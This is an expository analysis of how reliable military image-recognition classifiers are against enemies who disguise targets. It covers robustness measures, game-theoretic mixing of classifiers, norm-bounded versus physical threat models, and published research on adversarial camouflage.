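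The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that with tires on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognizing a plane. The War Zone treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore gave no error rates and named no weapon that the tires had fooled. Some observers thought the tires might also give a little physical protection. No public data compare how often missiles or drones missed bombers with and without tires, so the tires' effect in combat is unknown.

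Moore's main point was that if it takes six months to retrain a model to see past the tires, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Maven's engineers did not have this problem with snow. An enemy who changes the covering in response to what the defender's system does has begun tuning by trial, and its progress depends on how much it can observe and how many resources each attempt takes. With full optimization, each attempt takes far fewer resources because the enemy can make it on a copy of the program.

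### Three scales from the average to the worst case

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates average-case and worst-case robustness through μ, the share of random changes to a given image that make the classifier fail. Average-case robustness depends on how large μ is, while worst-case robustness depends only on whether μ is above zero. Three other measures fall between these two.

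The simplest one limits how far the enemy can shift the odds. Suppose it can make any input at most k times likelier than it was in testing. The inputs on which the classifier fails had total probability p in testing, so they now have at most k times that, and

failure rate ≤ min(1, kp).

If p = 0.0001, the limit is 1% for k = 100 and 100% for k = 10,000. The enemy can reach the limit by making every failing input k times as likely and the others rarer. An enemy who always fights in the worst of 30 equally common conditions has k = 30, which is how the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 15% in the earlier example.

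This scale suits natural shifts and enemies who can choose when and where to fight but cannot design the scene in detail. The defender can often estimate k. If 2% of the test images show snow and the enemy fights only in snow, k is 50, provided the snowy scenes are otherwise like those in the test. If the test had no snow, as seems to have been the case for early Maven, no finite k applies, so the limit is useless.

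An attacker who optimizes the input can make k, the factor by which an input becomes more likely than it was in testing, extremely large. Suppose the random noise used in testing raises or lowers each of 10,000 pixels by a fixed amount. Each pattern of changes then has a probability of 1 in 2^10,000, so an attacker who always uses the same pattern has a k of 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010. Testers cannot make p, the failure rate in testing, small enough to offset a k that large.

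Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale based on the L^q average. For each image, raise the loss from every allowed change to the power q, take the average over random changes, and then take the q-th root. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this comes to

L^q measure = μ^(1/q).

A higher q gives more weight to rare failures. If one in 10,000 changes causes failure, the measure is 0.0001 at q = 1 and 0.1 at q = 4, and it approaches 1 as q grows.

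The L^q measure is useful for comparing classifiers, and in principle for training them, because it changes smoothly between the two extremes. It is less useful to a commander, because the value of 0.1 at q = 4 is not the failure rate against any particular enemy, and nothing about an enemy determines which q to use. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make a similar criticism and add that the measure is hard to compute during training. They also point out that, even in the limit of large q, the measure leaves out failures whose probability under the random changes is exactly zero, which an enemy may still be able to produce.

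Robey and colleagues' own proposal, probabilistic robustness, sets a tolerance ρ. An image counts as a failure only if more than a share ρ of the allowed changes make the classifier err. The measure is then

the probability, over images, that μ > ρ.

If μ is 0.0001, the image passes at a tolerance of 0.001 but fails at 0.00001. Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case makes classifiers too conservative, because a few rare changes account for much of the loss in ordinary accuracy. On small photographs, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the test was to withstand 99% of the allowed changes.

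The three measures can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A fails on 1% of the changes to every image, while classifier B fails on every change to 1% of the images and never on the rest.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Limit if the enemy can make any input 10 times likelier | 10% | 10% |
| L^q measure at q = 4, averaged over images | 0.32 | 0.01 |
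| Probabilistic robustness: images that fail at a tolerance of 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Probabilistic robustness: images that fail at a tolerance of 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| Worst case, with images drawn at random | 100% | 1% |

At a tolerance ρ of 5%, classifier A looks perfect, but an enemy who can search through the changes makes it misclassify every image. The choice of ρ therefore depends on who selects the changes.

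The tolerance is sound when the changes to an image come from nature. If an image passes, the classifier fails on at most a share ρ of random changes to it, so the true failure rate can exceed the measured one by no more than ρ. A defender who accepts a tolerance of 1% risks at most one extra failure in a hundred, which may be worthwhile if the tolerance improves accuracy on ordinary images.

The same argument fails against an enemy who searches for the rare changes that cause errors. If 1 change in 10,000 works, an enemy who tries 10,000 random changes on a copy of the classifier has a 63% chance of finding one that does. A tolerance is therefore defensible only if something limits the search. If the enemy can make any change at most k times likelier, an image that passes with tolerance ρ is misclassified at most kρ of the time. To keep that rate at or below 1% when k is 10,000, the defender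 needs a tolerance of one in a million, and establishing that for a single image would take about 3 million random changes without a failure.

### Does robustness to natural shift predict robustness to attack?

Good performance under natural shift, such as a change of weather, mostly does not predict performance under attack, although poor performance is a reliable warning. Random changes rarely hurt Classifier A, for example, but changes chosen by an enemy always do. It is safer to infer that a classifier that withstands an enemy who can pick any weather and viewing angle also withstands whatever weather and angles occur by chance. This holds only for conditions that the threat model includes, so resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to snow.

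The experiments are consistent with this. The link that Ford and colleagues found between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error did not hold for networks trained on adversarial examples. Researchers often treat the two problems separately. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers altered images and shifts between datasets in different parts, with mostly different methods.

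In recent radar results, robustness to one natural shift did not predict robustness to another. Of the ten methods Liu and colleagues compared, the one that did best on new scenes, with 33.6%, came third from last when the direction of view changed. The method that did best on new directions did worst on new scenes. In Shaya's experiments, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but SARATR-X could recover more from the background alone, a difference the standard score did not show. Neither study attacked its networks, so neither directly measures how robustness to natural shifts relates to robustness to attacks. Still, a score that does not carry over from a new scene to a new angle is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against an enemy who searches for failures.

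An enemy doesn't need an optimizer to exploit a classifier that fails under natural shift, as long as the enemy can find or create the conditions that cause the failure. For example, the enemy can drive a vehicle from open ground into a wood, or wait for snow. If the classifier's answer depends partly on the ground around the vehicle, the enemy can alter the ground instead of the vehicle.

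## What does it mean to treat reliability as the value of a game?

The worst-case failure rate describes a single classifier that the enemy knows and responds to. A defender often has more freedom, since it may own several classifiers and be able to hide which one is running. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, extends the worst case to this situation. Reliability is then the success rate that the defender can guarantee when both sides choose as well as they can, which game theorists call the value of the game.

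To set up such a game, an analyst names the players, lists their options, states the payoff for each combination of choices, and specifies what each side knows when it chooses. Here the players are the defender, who chooses a classifier, and the enemy, who chooses a disguise or no disguise. The payoff is the probability that the classifier decides correctly. The defender wants this probability to be high and the enemy wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

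### Two classifiers and two disguises

Suppose the defender has two classifiers for recognizing tanks, and the enemy has two ways to disguise a tank. The table gives the share of tanks that each classifier recognizes. (The figures are invented.)

| | No disguise | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Classifier B | 95% | 85% | 30% | 30% |

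A does better than B in a test on randomly chosen tanks without disguises. But an enemy who knows that it faces A uses disguise 1, and A then recognizes only 20% of the tanks. An enemy who knows that it faces B uses disguise 2, and B then recognizes 30%. The defender should therefore field B if it must field a single classifier and cannot keep the choice secret. Under this rule, called maximin, the defender chooses the classifier whose lowest success rate is highest.

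The enemy can make the corresponding calculation from its side, called minimax. The best classifier for each case recognizes 98% of undisguised tanks, 85% of tanks with disguise 1 and 90% of tanks with disguise 2. The enemy's safest fixed choice is therefore disguise 1, which limits the defender to 85% whichever classifier it uses. The defender can guarantee at least 30%, and where the result falls between 30% and 85% depends on which side better predicts the other's choice.

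Both sides can do better by choosing at random, which is called a mixed strategy. (A pure strategy is a choice without randomness.) Before each engagement, let the defender draw A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The enemy may know q but does not see the result of the draw. The success rates are then

no disguise: 0.98q + 0.95(1 − q) = 0.95 + 0.03q

disguise 1: 0.20q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.85 − 0.65q

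disguise 2: 0.90q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.60q.

Drawing A more often raises the rate against disguise 2 and lowers it against disguise 1. The lower of the two rates is highest where they are equal, at q = 0.55/1.25 = 0.44. Both rates are then 56.4%, and the rate against undisguised tanks is 96.3%. The defender is now guaranteed 56.4%, nearly twice what B guarantees alone, without improving either classifier.

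The enemy can stop the defender from getting more than 56.4%. If the enemy uses disguise 1 with probability r and disguise 2 otherwise, A succeeds at a rate of 0.90 − 0.70r and B at a rate of 0.30 + 0.55r. At r = 0.48, both rates are 56.4%, so it doesn't matter which classifier the defender draws. Since the defender can also guarantee 56.4%, this is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finite lists of options has such a value. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

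The odds can be approximate, since a defender who tosses a fair coin between A and B still guarantees 52.5%. Compared with always fielding A, the 44:56 mix is 1.7 percentage points less reliable against undisguised tanks and 36.4 points more reliable against disguise 1.

Mixing A and B brings no benefit if the distribution of inputs stays the same whatever the defender does. The mix's success rate is then a weighted average of A's rate and B's rate, so the better of the two does at least as well alone. Ordinary testing therefore gives no reason to field B.

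### What each side knows when it chooses

The result depends heavily on information. The table shows the same two classifiers and two disguises under different assumptions.

| What the players know | Defender | Enemy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy sees which classifier it faces | Always B | Disguise 2 | 30% |
| The enemy knows the odds but not the draw | A 44%, B 56% | Either disguise | 56.4% |
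| Neither side knows the other's choice | A 44%, B 56% | Disguise 1 48%, disguise 2 52% | 56.4% |
| The defender knows the enemy's odds but not the disguise in use | Either classifier | Disguise 1 48%, disguise 2 52% | 56.4% |
| The defender identifies the disguise before it picks a classifier | B against disguise 1, A against disguise 2 | Disguise 1 | 85% |

In the three middle rows, it makes no difference who moves first. The defender can publish its odds without lowering its success rate, as long as the draw stays secret. If the enemy sees the draw before acting, the success rate is 20% when the draw gives A and 30% when it gives B, so the defender should go back to fielding B every time.

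Keeping the draw secret is therefore worth 26.4 points in this example. The defender also has to repeat the draw. If the defender draws once and keeps the same classifier on every drone for a year, the strategy is mixed only until the enemy works out which classifier it is facing.

### Moves and countermoves

Researchers first developed these ideas for spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described classification as a game between a classifier and an attacker who alters malicious inputs to evade it. Each player has its own payoffs, and each alteration has a cost. For a given input, the attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make the classifier label it innocent, and makes them only if the gain from the deception exceeds their cost. The paper lists aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets among similar problems.

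An equilibrium always exists in the special case where every change to an input either has the same unit cost or is impossible. An algorithm can then find it in time that grows polynomially with the number of possible inputs. But both players must know the exact probability of every input, which they never do in practice. In general the calculation is infeasible, since even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 possible classifiers, which is more than 10^308.

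Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a sequence of moves in which the defender starts with a classifier built for ordinary inputs, the attacker finds the best attack on it, and the defender builds the best classifier against that attack. They mostly stopped after this one round. In their spam experiments, the revised classifier could do much better than the original.

In the tank example, the two sides never stop switching. The defender starts with A, the enemy answers with disguise 1, the defender switches to B, the enemy switches to disguise 2, and the defender returns to A. A defender who stops after one round sees B recognize 85% of tanks in disguise 1, but this rate falls to 30% when the enemy switches to disguise 2. Similarly, the repaired versions of KataGo beat the attackers they had trained against but lost to new ones.

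Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, looked for a stable point instead. In their Nash prediction game, the defender chooses a classifier's settings while the attacker chooses how to transform the data, and neither sees the other's choice. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain. Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of their theorem on when such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) replaced the theorem in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*.

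The corrected theory guarantees at least one equilibrium under these conditions:

- Each side's loss is a convex and smooth function of the classifier's score, so it curves upward everywhere and has no jumps. Simply counting errors does not qualify, because the count jumps from 0 to 1.
- Each side also pays a strongly convex penalty, the defender for a complicated classifier and the attacker for changing the data.
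- The sets of available choices are convex, closed and bounded.

A unique equilibrium requires further conditions on the losses, penalties and cost factors. The theory also covers only classifiers whose score is a weighted sum of features, so it does not cover a deep network trained on raw pixels.

Uniqueness matters because the two sides' costs are not exact opposites. If they were, the game would be zero-sum, and the defender's equilibrium strategy would protect it whatever the attacker did. Without that protection, both sides may do arbitrarily badly if there are two equilibria and each side plays its part of a different one. The same can happen if the attacker is irrational or has looked at the classifier first.

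An attacker may be able to test a spam filter, and so see the defender's choice, before sending anything. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled this case separately as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. The defender leads. It predicts the attacker's best response to every possible classifier and picks the classifier that does best after that response. When several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender.

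This is maximin with separate loss functions for the two sides, and it is hard to compute because one optimization is nested inside another. Brückner and Scheffer made it manageable by assuming that the attacker's loss is convex and smooth and that the attacker can move inputs freely in feature space. Even then, standard methods find only a local optimum, meaning a classifier that small adjustments can't improve. The assumption of free movement also fits tanks poorly, because a tank can't take on an arbitrary combination of radar features.

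### Adversarial training as a game with the defender first

The most common way to make neural networks resist attack is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer searches for the change to each training input that harms the current network most, then adjusts the network to do better on the changed inputs. The aim is to find the settings θ that minimize

the average, over inputs (x, y) from P, of the largest loss L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε.

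Here f is the network with settings θ, and L measures how wrong its answer is. The defender chooses the network to minimize the largest L that the attacker can then cause by changing the input, so this is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) proved in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that this game has an equilibrium if the network has a fixed structure, its settings stay within fixed bounds and the loss is continuous. The equilibrium network is the one adversarial training aims for. If the loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, this network also has the highest accuracy under attack of all networks with the same structure and bounds.

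This result is about the best network that exists, which training may not find. The search for the most harmful change is also approximate. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that trainers usually take a limited number of steps up the slope of the loss, because exact optimization is infeasible for networks of moderate size. A stronger search may find harmful changes that training missed.

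The theorem also compares only fixed networks. In the tank example, B would rank first, with its guarantee of 30%, because the 56.4% requires a random draw.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

The endless cycle between A and B does not depend on these exact numbers. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that a broad class of these games has no pure equilibrium, meaning that whatever fixed choices the two sides make, at least one side can do better by changing its own. In their setting there are two classes, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere in the input space. The attacker can move each input a limited distance and incurs a penalty that depends either on the share of inputs it changes or on the average distance it moves them.

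The proof depends on the penalty for changing inputs. Because changes are penalized, the attacker alters only inputs close enough to the decision boundary for the change to work. Altered inputs from one class then fill a strip on the other side of the boundary, and the defender's best response is to reverse its answers there. The old attack then no longer works, and the attacker wants a new one.

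Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. In an example from Pinot and colleagues, two classes follow overlapping bell curves, and the attacker pushes every input as far toward the boundary as it can, even where this achieves nothing. The best boundary stays where it was, so the defender has no reason to move it.

It follows that, in games with a penalty, an attack designed to work against any classifier the defender might use is strictly weaker than one fitted to a known classifier. This limits how well an enemy can expect an attack to transfer between classifiers. It also follows that, for any fixed classifier, some random mix of two classifiers does better in the worst case. To build the mix, the defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, finds the classifier that performs best against that attack, and picks randomly between the two, using the original more than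 half the time. Pinot and colleagues proved this improvement only against attackers who do not randomize, and left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomize.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomize. Their attacker can move each input only a limited distance but faces no penalty for doing so, so their result does not settle the game with a penalty. Their example places inputs on a line. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at position 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

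One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another answers +1 only to the right of +1/2. Each gets a quarter of the inputs wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a coin, the attacker can still cause an error on every input of class +1 by moving it to 0, where both classifiers answer −1. But moving an input of class −1 to the left causes an error only in the first classifier, and moving it to the right only in the second. Attacks on class −1 therefore fail half the time, and the overall error rate under attack drops from 100% to 75%.

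The attacker can also toss a coin to choose between left and right. The defender then can't get its failure rate below 75%, even if it knows that the attacker is doing this. Meunier and colleagues proved that the lowest failure rate a defender can secure by announcing its mix first always equals the highest that an attacker can secure by announcing its mix first. In technical terms, the game has no duality gap.

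The proof requires a loss that is bounded, never negative and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. A loss that counts errors meets these conditions for ordinary neural networks if a tie counts as an error. The theorem guarantees that the two sides can get as close to an equilibrium as they like. An exact equilibrium also requires the defender to have a best mix of classifiers, which always exists if the number of classifiers is finite.

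The game's value can be hard to compute even when it is known to exist. For a neural network with many inputs, even finding the attacker's best response is usually NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

Mixing classifiers does not always help. In a simulation with ten simple classifiers and data clusters 3 units apart, Meunier and colleagues found that the best mix beat the best single classifier only when the attacker could move inputs by more than 2 units. A single classifier can be optimal if the classes are far enough apart relative to how far the attacker can move inputs. One would also be optimal in the tank example if B recognized 90% of tanks with disguise 2, because the defender could then use B alone and guarantee 85%.

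### What if disguises cost money?

A common objection to this approach is that a real enemy's goals are not exactly opposed to the defender's. A tank crew wants to survive, but it also has to move, shoot and stay within a budget. Brückner and Scheffer argue that a defender who assumes a purely hostile opponent is often too pessimistic and may end up with a worse classifier.

Suppose each disguise in the tank example costs the enemy c, measured as a fraction of what the enemy gains when a tank escapes recognition. The enemy then uses a disguise only if doing so raises the chance of escape by more than c. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same rule to people who adjust an application to suit a published classifier, such as parents who buy books because a school counts them.

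Disguise 1 raises the chance of escape against A from 2% to 80%, so it is worth up to 0.78 to the enemy. Disguise 2 is worth up to 0.65 against B. Against the 44:56 mix, either disguise raises the chance only from 3.7% to 43.6%, so neither is worth more than 0.40.

| Defender fields | Success rate if c = 0.3 | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 95% |
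| A 44%, B 56% | 56.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

At a cost of 0.5, the mix makes both disguises cost the enemy more than they gain, and the success rate jumps to 96.3%. The purely hostile model does not capture this benefit of mixing. Its pessimism did little harm in this case, because the 44:56 mix that the defender chose as protection against an enemy with no costs works even better against an enemy who has them.

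If one disguise costs more than the other, the order of moves matters again. Suppose disguise 1 costs the enemy 0.2 and disguise 2 is free. If the defender makes a binding announcement that it will draw A slightly less than 60% of the time, the enemy prefers disguise 2, and the success rate is almost 66%. Without a binding announcement, the defender would be tempted to field A every time against an enemy who always used disguise 2. The enemy would foresee this and mix its disguises, and the rate would stay at 56.4%. The extra ten points depend on the cost estimate. If disguise 1 is actually free, the enemy will use it and the rate will fall to 46%.

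In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) solved a class of games in which the attacker chooses among attacks of different worth and loses a fixed amount if caught. The defender also loses from false alarms caused by innocent users. In most cases the defender must randomize, but only among threshold rules, which raise the alarm when an attack of the observed kind would be worth more than some amount. With 20 possible attacks, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from about a million to 21. The attacker imitates innocent users, but only in the kinds of behavior that bring it the most.

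These results assume that the attacker keeps its reward even when the defender catches it. Dritsoula and colleagues say this holds for fake news, which earns money before anyone removes it, but not for an email that a filter blocks. The assumption would hold reasonably well for a reconnaissance drone that sends back pictures until someone identifies it, but not for a tank that a missile destroys as soon as the defender recognizes it.

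### Putting probabilities on the enemy's choices

Standard game theory also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and options, and knows that the other side knows its own. Armies work hard to prevent this. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected early on to assuming that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to succeed.

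In the zero-sum tank game, the defender can mostly ignore this objection. The 56.4% holds whether or not the enemy is well informed, and the defender needs only the table of success rates to calculate it. The objection is stronger when the game includes costs, because the defender then has to know what the enemy values.

Rios Insua and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative called adversarial risk analysis. The defender gives each possible enemy choice a probability and picks the option with the best expected result. To estimate those probabilities, the defender draws plausible values for the enemy's costs and beliefs at random, works out the enemy's best choice for those values, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which a disguise is the best choice is the defender's estimate of the probability that the enemy will use it.

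Suppose the defender knows only that both disguises cost the same, and considers every cost between 0 and 1 equally likely. The enemy will see the defender's odds before it acts. If the defender fields A, the enemy uses disguise 1 whenever the cost is below 0.78, so the expected success rate is

0.78 × 20% + 0.22 × 98% = 37.2%.

The same calculation gives 52.8% for B and 80.4% for the 44:56 mix, so the mix is the best choice available. The method leads to the cautious strategy without assuming a purely hostile enemy.

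Average-case reliability leads to a different decision when neither side sees the other's choice. Suppose the defender's intelligence officers expect no disguise half the time, disguise 1 in 10% of cases and disguise 2 in 40%. A's expected success rate is then 87%, against 68% for B and 76.4% for the mix. The defender should field A every time, since a mix can never beat the better classifier once the probabilities are fixed. If the forecast is right, this gains 10.6 points over the mix. But if the enemy always uses disguise 1, A's success rate is 20%, which is 36.4 points below the mix's 56.4%.

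A Bayesian would answer that the officers should have included this doubt in their probabilities. If they think there is more than about a 23% chance that the enemy will always use disguise 1, the calculation switches to B. That is a fair reply, but it still leads to a single classifier. An enemy who can reproduce the reasoning will know which one and choose the disguise that works best against it.

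To guard against that, the defender would have to estimate what the enemy believes about the defender, then what the enemy thinks the defender believes about the enemy, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues accept this regress and suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a neutral distribution there.

An ordinary random test is an extreme case of the Bayesian approach, in which the tester is certain that the enemy will do nothing. Adversarial risk analysis is clearly better than that, and it uses intelligence that maximin ignores, but it does not provide a guarantee. A defender who relies on it should also calculate how low the success rate would fall if the enemy did something unexpected, and compare that rate with the value of the game.

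### The value depends on the list of options

The most serious objection to both approaches is that the 56.4% is guaranteed only against the three options in the table, which an analyst wrote. If the enemy has a third disguise that leaves both classifiers at 10%, the value of the real game is at most 10%, whatever the mix of A and B. Adding an option for the enemy never raises the value and adding a classifier for the defender never lowers it, so an analyst who has thought harder about the defender's options than the enemy's will tend to get a figure that is too high.

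The list can also be too coarse. In the table, the enemy picks one disguise for all its tanks. But an enemy with a copy of A could try both disguises on each tank and use whichever one works. Its success rate against A would then be between 80% and 90%, depending on how often the disguises fail on the same tanks.

The entries in the table are estimates too, each a success rate for one classifier against one disguise, measured on a random sample. Sampling errors in these entries have a limited effect on the game's value. If A recognizes 25% of tanks with disguise 1 instead of 20%, the value rises from 56.4% to 57.5%, because A meets disguise 1 in only about a fifth of engagements. A missing column can distort the value far more than an inaccurate entry, so finding out what the enemy could do to a tank is usually a better use of the analyst's time than measuring the known disguises more precisely.

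## Which changes to the input can an enemy actually make?

The value of the game depends on A(x), the set of changes that the analyst allows the enemy in the definition of the worst-case failure rate. Researchers describe this set in two main ways. A norm-bounded set contains every sufficiently small change to the digital image. A physically realizable set contains the changes the enemy can make to an object or its surroundings before the sensor records them. A classifier can withstand nearly every change in one set and still fail against changes in the other.

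### Limits on the digital image

Let δ be the list of changes to an image's n brightness values, which run from 0 to 1. A norm measures the size of such a list, and the norm-bounded set contains all images x + δ in which that size is at most ε. Two common choices are

maximum norm: the largest |δᵢ| ≤ ε

sum-of-squares norm: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε.

In a gray image of 800 by 800 pixels, a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. Changing them all by that much gives a sum-of-squares norm of about 25. A sum-of-squares limit of 25 would also let the attacker turn a square of 25 by 25 pixels from black to white, which changes each of those pixels by 32 times the maximum-norm limit. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey, lists a third measure, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how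 much each one changes.

Norms define the problem exactly, so two laboratories that use the same images and the same ε can compare their results. A small enough change surely does not change the true class, so nobody has to relabel millions of altered images. Norms also allow proofs. Randomized smoothing, for example, takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the outcome. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced this measure of robustness meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Evaluation turned out to be hard, and later attacks showed that 18 published defenses were weaker than first reported.

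### Limits on the physical object

In a physical attack, the enemy chooses a design z, such as a paint scheme or an arrangement of netting, from the designs it can build. The circumstances t, which include the viewing angle, range, light, weather and the sensor's own processing, then turn this design into the image t(z) that reaches the classifier. The enemy has little control over t.

Materials restrict z, because printers and paints cannot reproduce every color. This restriction may weaken an attack less than one would expect. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a 2026 paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, limited its patterns to fixed camouflage palettes and optimized only the layout of 256 colored cells. On computer-generated people dressed in these patterns, a detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes misses and false alarms)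 was 0.26 to 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for random layouts in the same colors. Changing the palette afterwards removed most of the effect, so faded or badly mixed paint might do the same. Nobody has yet tested the patterns on real cloth.

Cost and mobility also limit the changes an enemy can make. A pattern large enough to work from high altitude may suit a fixed site but not a truck. The sensor can also blur or rescale the pattern. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that the attacks that worked best on digital ballots were not the ones that worked best after the ballots were printed and scanned.

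Human inspection limits decoys more than disguises when analysts check only what the classifier reports. A decoy has to fool the analysts as well as the classifier, but analysts never see a disguised object that the classifier misses, so the disguise can look odd to a person. If analysts also check a sample of the raw imagery, they might notice an odd-looking disguise.

### Why neither set contains the other

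An enemy outside the defender's network cannot adjust individual pixels, so it cannot make most of the changes in the norm-bounded set. But it can park a tank behind a wreck or throw a net over the tank, which changes many pixels by far more than 3%. Even shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, is usually a large change in any of these norms.

Defenses built for one set of changes often fail against the other. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks that used small changes. When they altered the background freely but left each digit and a narrow margin around it intact, the classifier failed on every image. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at random, needed a median of six tries to cause an error and no knowledge of the classifier.

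*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested norm-based defenses, which are built to resist small changes to the input, against digital simulations of two physical attacks. One attack put a computed pattern on eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of a face image. Under strong attack, the best network trained against small changes recognized fewer than 40% of faces, and the accuracy of randomized smoothing often fell to nearly zero. The other attack put stickers on stop signs, and the best accuracy was just under 50% for training and slightly above 60% for smoothing. The same defenses did much better against small changes, so the failures probably came from the threat model rather than the training.

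Wu and colleagues then trained networks against a rectangle of arbitrary content placed anywhere in the image, and these networks were highly robust to the physical attacks. But *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) reports that this defense does not withstand norm-bounded changes.

### Optimizing one design for many views

The enemy does not know the angle from which a drone will look, so it needs a design that works from most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation. It replaces the single image in an ordinary attack with an average over a distribution T of simulated views. Let x be the object's original surface, x′ the altered one and y* the class that the attacker wants the classifier to report. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximizes

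E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

E is the average over views, and P is the probability the classifier assigns to y*. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. An enemy who doesn't care whether a tank looks altered can set λ to zero.

At each step, the program renders the object in a batch of random views. It calculates how the color of each point on the surface affects the classifier's answer, then changes the colors in the direction that best fools the classifier on average across those views. The attacker needs the classifier or a good substitute to do this.

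Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface optimized to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many angles, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. They also optimized a baseball to be labeled an espresso, and the classifier labeled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

These results show that a physical design can work from many angles, but they are little evidence about range because the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The method guarantees nothing for views outside T, and a wider T generally requires a more visible change. It also optimizes an average over T, which suits views that arise by chance. A defender who can circle the object until the disguise fails is choosing the view t, and may need only the two photographs in a hundred that the classifier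 labels as a turtle.

### Gilmer's critique

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defenses had picked the wrong set. They found the same rules in more than fifty papers: the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They proposed five sets of options instead, ordered here from narrow to wide. (The military examples are added for illustration.)

| The attacker may supply | Possible military case |
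|---|---|
| A change nobody can tell from the original | Altering a video stream that an operator is also watching |
| Any change that preserves the content | Hiding a particular tank where it stands |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Passing a military truck off as a civilian one |
| Anything with the required content | Hiding any working missile launcher, at any site |
| Anything at all | Drawing fire onto junk |

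They could not find a real system whose attacker would be limited to the first row. Researchers often cited subtly altered stop signs that might fool self-driving cars, but a vandal could knock the sign over, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Defenses against small changes also tend to raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which helps an attacker who tries those instead.

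Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in part. He argued that how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors matters more for security than how many there are, and that research on small changes may still pay off as basic science. Both points are reasonable, but a norm-bounded failure rate still doesn't estimate what a real enemy can achieve.

Later experience mostly supports the critique. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that real attackers tend to use much simpler techniques than the optimization methods researchers study. Those products are not target classifiers, but attackers of both have the same incentive to use the easiest method that works.

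### RAND's case that the risk is small

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, applies a similar argument to war. In its scenario, the United States searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and the enemy tries to hide it. The report concludes that optimized attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defense uses than academic work implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge, and the report's trials with printed patches and simulated radar reflectors suggested that they are hard to carry out physically. Ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective.

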